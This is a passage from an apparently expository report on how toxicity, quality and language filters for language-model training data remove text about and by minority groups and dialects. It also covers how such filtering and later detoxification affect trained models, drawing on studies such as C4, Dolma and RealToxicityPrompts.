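| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The guard models were much better at finding hate in polite words, but each flagged at least a quarter of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard flagged more of these than the word list did, but it also had the highest AUC, 0.87, so a higher threshold would help it. In Arabic, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the two larger models ranked the sentences barely better than chance. The researchers, who have ties to a company that builds moderation tools, point out that the guard models were not designed for this task.

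Classifiers still have particular trouble with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The models' agreement with the majority of labellers, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, on which nearly every model did worse than chance. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

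The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the labellers were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the models given the basic instructions apparently were not. The models, which included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, were also far from the strongest available in 2026.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions raised F1 for four of the models and lowered it for two. The F1 of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when Chance and Chang's instructions stated that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore had the same drawback as raising the threshold, because more real abuse got through.

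Dorn and colleagues tried telling models who wrote the text. When they told Llama 2 that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, its precision on reclaimed slurs stayed at about 0.2. It rose to 0.40 only after they added four worked examples with explanations. Corpus builders can supply such examples, but they usually don't know who wrote a text.

Dialect can also affect models that judge quality. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They matched human preferences four percentage points less often on average for text in African American English, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text. A builder who replaces a toxicity classifier with a language model therefore still has to measure its false positive rate for each group and dialect.

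## How much text about and by minority groups the filters remove

Several teams have run filters on real web pages and measured how much text they removed, because tests on template sentences and labelled tweets can show only whether a filter treats groups unequally. Among filters meant to remove harmful text, the block list used to build C4 caused the largest losses. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of well-known people in every group tested, though one removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men.

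### The pages that C4's block list removed

C4 was built from a copy of the web made in April 2019. Its block list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list.

The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and a single listed word was enough to remove a page.

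Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming or infant care.

They also searched for 22 groups of identity words, such as "lesbian", "Muslim", "woman" and "white", and measured how strongly each went with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), can be written as

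PMI = log (share of pages with the term that the list removed ÷ share of all pages that the list removed)

A PMI of 0 means that the list removed pages with the term at the average rate, and a positive value means a higher rate. Words for sexual orientations scored highest. These included "heterosexual", so the list was probably filtering out any discussion of sexuality. Such filtering affects gay and lesbian people more because pages about them often name their orientation.

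The researchers then read a sample of removed pages, apparently 50 mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the removed pages were the kind the list was meant to catch. Because the samples were so small, the true shares could be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

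To study dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a program that assigns each page to the variety of English its words most resemble. The program was trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity for the places where they were posted. The block list removed 42% of pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were assigned to white-aligned English and 0.07% to African American English.

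Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted about 447,000 pages in African American English without the block list and 281,000 with it, a loss of 37%. The 166,000 lost pages were only about 0.6% of everything the list removed, so a dataset builder looking through the removed pages would rarely come across one.

### Checking the dialect labels

These figures depend on how well the program recognises the dialect, and it does this poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to read 1,054 texts from C4 that the program had labelled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

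Even among the C4 texts that did contain features of African American English, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. Together, the judgements suggest that speakers of African American English wrote only about a fifth of the pages that the program assigned to the dialect.

The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages the program classified as being in the dialect, and the rate for real speakers' pages could be higher or lower. There is some evidence that the block list removed real speakers' text too. Deas and colleagues searched the pages for 17 grammatical features, including the missing verb in "he running", and found that the block list made all of them less common.

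The list also removed some text that speakers of the dialect might not mind losing. The three readers judged a larger share of the removed texts than of the kept texts to be stereotyped or unsuitable for a language model to produce. Of the kept texts, they judged 24.5% stereotyped and 28.9% unsuitable. But they barely agreed on either question, with kappas of −0.02 and 0.19.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, quality or toxicity on another web collection. Thirteen, including Dolma's toxicity classifier, were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in white mainstream English. Dolma's own check could not have revealed this because it compared countries, not dialects within a country. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already warned that toxicity filters might reduce a model's coverage of African American English.

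The new test, however, has the same weakness as the old one. It used texts that the dialect program gave a probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had confirmed less than a third of the program's labels in that range in C4. Some filters may have been correctly giving low scores to lists of search terms.

### Filters that look for quality or English

Quality and language filters may remove a page before any harm filter is applied. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studies ten filters, six for quality and four for recognising English, none of which targets hate speech or toxicity.

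The researchers used website owners' descriptions of themselves to learn who had written a page. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it, and ran the filters on another page from the same site. They did not study race or gender, because people seldom state these on such pages and a program could easily infer them incorrectly.

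For most filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A quality filter trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit removed 31% of pages by home inspectors and about a quarter of those by estate agents. A filter trained to prefer Wikipedia articles removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma". When they instead kept only the top 10%, the Reddit filter kept 43% of pages by game developers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five quality filters that use a trained model, although the relationship was weak.

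The language filters mainly affected pages associated with Asia. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first test for English. Some pages contained a translation alongside the English text, and on others the filters mistook the names of people, places or products for another language. Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length.

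To find the cause of losses like these, a corpus builder has to record which step removed each page. Without that record, someone who compares the finished corpus with the raw web could easily blame a toxicity filter.

### What developers report

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to make such a check. Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose study appeared in its final form in March 2026, read 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets, and sorted the ways of keeping harmful text out into eight:

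- taking text only from trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
- collecting pages that people have recommended
- removing text that does not resemble approved text
- using a toxicity classifier
- applying word lists or other rules
- blocking web addresses
- involving people in choosing or checking the data
- following an internal safety policy

Early models such as BERT were trained on text from trusted sources. Several later teams described their filters in detail or published both the filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus, but recent reports tend to be vague. The report on Google's Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

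The survey lists ten models whose reports mention no filtering for harm. GPT-4 is among them, but Dolma's builders found a short description of GPT-4's filters in OpenAI's documentation, so the developers of other listed models may also have filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to protect minority groups from the side effects of filtering, with Dolma's comparison of varieties of English as an exception.

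### Seven filters and the people they remove

The same study tested seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. A program found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. The researchers grouped the people by gender (men or women) and by origin (Western or "post-colonial"). The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

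| | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| **Removed by word lists** | | | | |
| C4's block list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list for hate speech | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| **Removed by toxicity classifiers** | | | | |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
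| FastText, as used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| **Removed by quality filters** | | | | |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed more than any of the classifiers did. Its most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name. The study looked only at sentences that name someone, so part of the 2.3% for Western men is probably harmless sentences about men called Dick. In an ordinary sample of sentences, the gap between men and women might be wider.

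FastText and profanity-check removed three to four times as large a share of mentions of Western women as of Western men. For Perspective, the difference between 0.11% and 0.13% is about five mentions of Western women per sample, too few to matter.

The classifiers also disagreed about which sentences to remove. FastText flagged 2,649 and profanity-check 2,155, but only 35.8% of the sentences FastText flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. Both flagged about 950 of the roughly 3,900 sentences that at least one of them flagged. Two filters can therefore remove largely different text and still produce almost the same gap between men and women, so replacing one with the other would change what is lost without making the loss more equal.

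Occupations explain part of the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and classifiers flagged, though it was not in the top five before filtering. "Model" likewise entered the top five for post-colonial women. The men in the removed sentences were mostly actors, writers and politicians, much like the men in the full sample. Many builders want to remove pornography, so for them some of these deletions are correct. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not label the removed sentences as harmful or harmless, so the 0.9% is a removal rate, not a false positive rate.

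The quality filters reversed this pattern, removing a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. Women's share of all mentions was 21.5% before filtering and would be 24.7% after the filter based on Reddit recommendations. But the quality filters do not remedy the other filters' effects, because they kept most of the harmful text and removed between an eighth and almost half of the rest.

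All these counts cover only people with an entry in Wikidata, who are mostly well known. They leave out sentences about "gay men" or "my sister", and they do not measure who wrote the page.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched for words for genders and nationalities as well as names, so that they included general mentions of groups. They tested four filters and three guard models on sentences from about 103,000 web documents. If both kinds of system flag text about a group too often, that text could be removed from the training data and again from a chatbot's answers.

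The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged for each group. Cisgender people, in the first comparison, are those who are not transgender.

| | Transgender / cisgender | Women / men | Central America / Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word lists** | | | |
| C4's block list | 76.8 / 48.5 | 61.4 / 47.3 | 99.3 / 46.4 |
| Hatebase | 3.5 / 5.7 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 15.1 |
| **Classifiers** | | | |
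| FastText, as used for Dolma | 20.5 / 23.0 | 25.5 / 23.5 | 8.1 / 29.0 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| **Guard models** | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 / 21.5 | 30.1 / 19.4 | 95.9 / 6.5 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 / 33.0 | 43.3 / 31.3 | 65.9 / 26.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 / 43.6 | 56.5 / 42.1 | 98.7 / 37.9 |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guard models flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for C4's block list and the guard models, but not for the classifiers. FastText flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, and women only slightly more often than men. However, it flagged people questioning their gender 50.9% of the time, about twice as often as men. HateBERT flagged almost nothing at its default threshold, so its results neither support nor contradict the conclusion.

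The guard models agreed more with C4's list than with any other filter, with kappas from 0.25 to 0.50. C4's list consists largely of sexual words, so sexual content may account for much of this agreement and may also explain the figures for Central America. Rates close to 100% suggest that many of those sentences came from a few similar pages, such as advertisements, but the paper does not investigate this. Its confidence intervals for the group rates treat every sentence as independent, even if several come from the same page.

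Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not error rates for the web. The sample must have included some unflagged sentences too, because the filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. They would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. In the earlier study, C4's list removed no more than 4.2% of any group's mentions.

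Rates among flagged sentences can even rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences about each of two groups, and several filters together flag 1,000 about group A and 500 about group B. A block list flags 480 of those about A and 380 of those about B. That is 48% of the flagged sentences about A and 76% of those about B. As a share of all sentences, it is 0.48% for A and 0.38% for B, so the list removes less of the text about B.

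The same problem may explain why FastText treated men and women almost equally here, although in the earlier study it removed three times as large a share of the mentions of Western women as of men. If all the filters flag women more often, each filter can still account for a similar share of the flagged sentences for both sexes.

### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged.

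These figures probably exaggerate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. For example, if guard models agreed with 80% of a filter's flags and disputed the rest, readers might keep half of the agreed sentences and 95% of the disputed ones. They would then keep 59% of everything the filter flags, but 86% of a sample in which 80% of the sentences are disputed. Weighting each kind of sentence by how common it is in the corpus would correct this.

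The students also agreed only 85% of the time (kappa 0.46), and two people cannot represent all the groups concerned. Still, their judgements show that at least some readers found much of the flagged text worth keeping. One example, from a film review, describes "a blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters. FastText also flagged a medical description of how to examine a wart.

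### Small losses, unequal losses and lost testimony

By one measure, a loss of 0.9% is trivial. In the study of named people, FastText's deletions would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.4%. Men already get nearly four mentions on the web for each mention of a woman, and correcting FastText's bias would do very little to change that.

The ratio between groups still matters because a rule that deletes whole documents can turn the same bias into a much larger loss, as the earlier dialect example showed. A low average can also hide heavy losses in particular subjects or dialects. If the 0.9% consisted mostly of pages about sexual health or women's experience of harassment, a model would lose much of what it could learn on those subjects. For a dialect that makes up less than 0.1% of a corpus, losing a third of its pages is serious even if that is only a few pages.

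Counts of removed mentions also give the same weight to an attack on a group as to an account by one of its members. Someone who describes being abused in the street may repeat the slur, and a word list then removes the description along with the abuse. The two students, explaining their decisions, cited hate speech or discrimination as a reason to remove text 14 times and first-person testimony as a reason to keep it 16 times. They cited the representation of racial groups as a reason to keep text 37 times and racialised objectification as a reason to remove it 32 times.

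When a filter removes slurs aimed at a group, the corpus mentions that group less often, but few of the group's members would object. A filter that removes members' own accounts of their experiences leaves the group described mostly by other people. Dataset builders can tell which kind of text was lost only by reading some of what the filter removed.

### A group audit

A builder can run the following audit before deleting anything.

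1. Draw a random sample of whole documents from the unfiltered corpus, with extra documents from any genre or group that would otherwise be too rare to measure. Run every filter on it, including those for language and quality, and record which ones would remove each document.
2. Mark the documents about or by each group. The identity words that Dodge and colleagues published are a good start for mentions, and "about" pages identify some authors. For dialect, use a program only to find candidates, and have speakers confirm them.
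3. For each group, divide the removed documents by all the group's documents, flagged or not. Report the numbers as well as the percentages, in documents and in tokens, and the group's share of the corpus before and after.
4. Sample and label removed and kept documents by score band, as when setting the threshold, but separately for each group and for the rest of the corpus. Include members of the group among the labellers where possible.
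5. For acceptable documents that the filter removed, note whether they contain testimony, quotation, reclaimed slurs or plain mentions of the group.
6. Calculate the false positive rate and the share of harmful documents missed, separately for each group.

Here is an invented result for a corpus of a million documents, after scaling up from the sample.

| | Mention gay or lesbian people | All other documents |
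|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 800 (8%) | 19,800 (2%) |
| Acceptable documents removed | 400 | 5,940 |
| Harmful documents kept | 184 | 9,702 |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Harmful documents missed | 32% | 41% |

The filter removed documents mentioning gay or lesbian people at four times the rate of other documents. Some of that difference is justified, because 5.8% of the documents mentioning gay or lesbian people are harmful, compared with 2.4% of the others. But the false positive rate was seven times as high for these documents, so the removal rates alone would have understated the problem. If the false positive rate had been the same for both groups, the filter would have wrongly removed about 60 documents mentioning gay or lesbian people instead of 400.

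The last row is just as necessary. Sabadin and colleagues found that when an audit reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A filter that doesn't work in a language may flag nothing in it, so its false positive rate is zero but it catches no hate speech.

They also show that comparing the best-treated group with the worst exaggerates the gap, because chance alone makes some groups look better than others. Suppose a filter wrongly flags the same 5% of acceptable documents in each of ten groups, and the builder reads 200 from each. The highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by almost five percentage points. With 2,000 documents from each group, the gap would be about 1.5 points.

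To see whether the largest gap could be due to chance, the builder can shuffle the group labels among the acceptable documents, measure the largest gap again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The notes from step 5 help the builder decide what to change. If a few listed words cause most of the wrong removals, the builder can take them off the list. If the filter mostly removes testimony or quotations, a large language model or a person can read the flagged documents for that group before anyone deletes them. The builder should then repeat the audit on new documents, because a filter adjusted to fix the errors in one sample will look better on that sample than on the rest of the corpus.

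## What filtering does to the model trained on the corpus

Losing some acceptable text may be worth it if the filter makes the model better. Early experiments, from 2020 to 2023, mostly tested this on base models, which have only been pretrained. Most people now use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Experiments since 2025 have found that a cleaner corpus can make these models harder to detoxify.

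### How much toxic output falls

Many of these studies use a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). A model continues each of about 100,000 sentence openings 25 times, and Perspective scores each continuation for toxicity. The model fails on an opening if at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. This is a demanding standard, because a model that writes something toxic 2% of the time would fail on about 40% of openings (1 − 0.98²⁵).

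For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind team trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each on C4, all for the same number of steps. The team trained one on the corpus as published and the other three after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively.

| Training text | Documents kept | Failed on toxic openings | Failed on ordinary openings | Failed with no opening |
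|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

C4 had already been through its block list, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. Filtering still cut the failure rates considerably, but even the model trained with the strictest filter failed on two in five toxic openings. Checking the output worked better. The unfiltered model failed on 31% of toxic openings and 5% of ordinary ones when it wrote up to four continuations for each opening and the team kept one that a separate classifier scored as harmless.

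The test stops each continuation after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, so a harmless word cut off after "ass" can get a high score. When the team repeated the test with longer continuations that ended on complete sentences, the strictest filter lowered failures on ordinary openings from 37% to 4%.

The DeepMind team had used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the models, so they also asked people to rate 300 continuations from each model. The raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But the correlation between Perspective's scores and the raters' judgments fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

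A filtered model seldom writes the kind of abuse that Perspective detects, so false positives make up a larger share of its high scores, which is the base-rate problem again. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. A developer who kept filtering until no continuations scored above 0.5 would mostly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

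### Writing toxic text and recognising it

A model that has read little abuse may also be worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models, starting from a version of C4 to which the block list had not been applied. It tried five Perspective thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one, as well as the block list alone and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents.

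To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic or hateful text and calculated its AUC on four test sets. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions from about 30 datasets. The last two columns give the average change from the unfiltered model, in percent.

| Filter | Text kept | Failed on toxic openings | Failed on ordinary openings | Recognition | Question answering |
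|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Block list | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8 | not given |
| Inverse | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.7 |

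The filters that most reduced toxic output also most weakened the model's ability to recognize toxic text. The loss was small until the strictest threshold, and even there it varied by test set. On ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minority groups, AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.902. On the hardest part of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, it fell from 0.842 to 0.756. The DeepMind team found a similar loss when it built a toxicity classifier on its models' internal representations, with F1 falling from 0.78 for the unfiltered model to 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one.

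These results support one of the KLUE team's reasons for leaving hate speech in its pretraining corpus, which was that a model needs to have seen such language to help detect it. The *Guide* recommends the inverse filter for a model meant mainly for moderation. A general-purpose model has to both recognise abuse and avoid writing it, because a chatbot needs to recognise abuse to refuse to write it.

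The block list in the table reduced toxic output about as much as a classifier with a threshold of 0.7, but it removed 21% of the text, compared with 14% for the classifier.

The two studies' thresholds aren't comparable, although both used Perspective on C4. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents in the DeepMind study, while the looser threshold of 0.3 kept only 61% in the later one. The later corpus included pages that the block list would have removed, and Jigsaw may have retrained Perspective between the studies. The share of text kept is a better basis for comparison. A model trained on 57% of its corpus failed on 56% of toxic openings, and one trained on 61% failed on 55%.

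Quality filters, by contrast, raised the *Guide*'s overall measure of toxic output by 7% to 11%. One likely reason is that books get high quality scores but contain a lot of swearing and sex. In a separate experiment on another corpus, the Pile, dropping all books lowered toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%. The trade-off therefore also appears when a builder chooses sources without using a toxicity classifier.

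### Loss, perplexity and general ability

To measure how well a model has learned a kind of text, researchers check how well it predicts text it has not seen. At each token, the model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × (sum of ln p over all n tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better.

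Training with the DeepMind team's strictest filter raised the model's loss on the least toxic C4 documents from 2.30 to 2.47, or from a perplexity of about 10 to 12. On documents that Perspective scored 0.5 or more, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, or from a perplexity of about 14 to 34. The filter is partly meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but those documents include false positives that the model should be able to handle.

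Overall, the strictest filter raised loss about as much as shrinking the model to less than a third of its size would have. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from clues much earlier in the text, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Human raters still found the filtered model's short continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as without filtering. The mildest filter, which removed 15% of documents, lowered LAMBADA accuracy only to 48.5%.

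In the *Guide*, models also got worse at answering questions as the toxicity filter became stricter. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That is probably not the whole explanation, because their quality filters removed up to 54% of the text and still improved question answering slightly.

Soldaini and colleagues found the opposite. Their test models, with 1.2 billion parameters, generally did better with Dolma's stricter filter. Two differences may explain this. First, Dolma's filters deleted single sentences, while the *Guide* deleted whole documents. The documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average and tended to have higher quality scores, so deleting them removed a lot of well-written text along with the offensive parts. Second, Soldaini and colleagues drew their training samples from a very large pool, so strict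 filtering was unlikely to leave a small test model short of text. Unlike Trhlik and colleagues' work with their BabyLM, neither study included a control with the same amount of text deleted at random.

The choice of filter can matter more than the amount of filtering. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), a block list lowered the trained model's LAMBADA accuracy from 68.0% to 62.2% and its maximum toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.88. Another filter removed a document if a language model assigned a high likelihood to any of four prewritten hateful or political statements, such as "Black people are inferior to white people", as its continuation. With this filter, accuracy was 67.5% and the toxicity score fell to 0.78.

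### Large models and unfiltered text

All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the harm filtering does to a model may depend on its size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions. The filters, none of which targeted toxicity, selected English text, removed repetitive pages or selected for signs of quality, and kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text.

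The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens, filtered it in each of the five ways, and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time. The smallest, with 15 million parameters, learned more from most of the filtered versions than from the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text, if they trained long enough. Some even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it has learned from good text.

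The more data there is, the more computation it takes to reach the point where unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens to reach that point, but about ten passes through a pool of ten billion. Extending the trend to a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Developers with less computing power than that still have a reason to filter for quality.

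This result weakens one argument for deletion, that bad text makes a model less capable. But a very large model could learn more from the unfiltered web and still write more abuse. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on clean text such as C4 and educational pages, and did not test the models' output for toxicity. They also did no training after pretraining.

### Text about and by minority groups

Filtering can raise a model's loss more for some groups than the average shows. The DeepMind team measured loss separately on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of four ethnic backgrounds. Its unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. It also raised the loss more on sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans.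 The increase was largest on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

To measure the effect on dialect, the team used tweets that a program had labeled as African American English or white-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so its labels should be more reliable here than on web pages. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53, a perplexity of about 250) than on the white-aligned ones (4.77, or about 120). Filtering widened this gap, perhaps because Perspective gives high scores to the dialect more often. It scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. But C4 contained very little of the dialect even before filtering, so some of the damage may come from losing informal writing in general.

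The team also used these tweets as openings. According to Perspective, the unfiltered model failed on 72% of the African American English openings and 59% of the others. Strict filtering reduced these rates to 22% and 14%. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering, though they read only 100 continuations for each dialect and model. The dialect gap in the scores therefore seems to come largely from Perspective.

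Loss can also miss serious bias. Suppose a program checks a model's drafts and lets through only one in a hundred of those that mention an actress. No text becomes less than a hundredth as likely as before. For a text of n tokens and a lowest acceptance rate of a, this means

increase in loss ≤ −(ln a) ÷ n

With 100 tokens and a rate of 0.01, the loss rises by at most 0.046, even though the model hardly ever mentions actresses. The proof applies to filtering a model's output, but the DeepMind team warns that filtering the training text can cause similar problems. A large rise in a group's loss is good evidence of harm, but harm can also occur when the rise is small.

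Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reported much larger effects, but mostly from methods that do not filter training text. They began with a finished copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

| Method | What it does | Changes the training text? |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Trains the model further on non-toxic comments | Yes, but only after pretraining |
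| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | No |
| GeDi | Uses a second, smaller language model to change the probability of each word | No |
| Output filtering | Writes ten continuations and keeps the least toxic | No |

The tests used harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400. These figures show what a biased classifier can do when it intervenes at every word, but they don't estimate the effect of using the same classifier to delete documents before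 training.

DAPT is the closest of the four to corpus filtering. It too raised perplexity more on African American English and on mentions of minorities than on white-aligned English. Crowdworkers rated its writing about as fluent as the original model's, unlike that of the other three, but found it strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English. The comparison with corpus filtering is still imperfect, because GPT-2 had already been trained on unfiltered text before DAPT trained it further on comments from news sites. It may have become worse at the dialect simply because those comments contained little of it.

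### What happens after further training

Developers rarely release a base model without training it further, and this changes the case for filtering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added 4chan posts to make up from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

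They then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. The first was an instruction to be respectful, and the second was fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The fourth, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score on openings from ToxiGen, then on those from RealToxicityPrompts.

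| Treatment | Only C4 | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

In the first row, as in the earlier studies, the base model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained only on C4. After each treatment, however, it was less toxic than the C4 model.

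Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than separate internal directions to store them in, so some concepts have to share. If toxicity shares a direction with harmless concepts, pushing against it damages them too. For a concept with direction v, they measure

entanglement = the largest |v · w| for the direction w of any other concept

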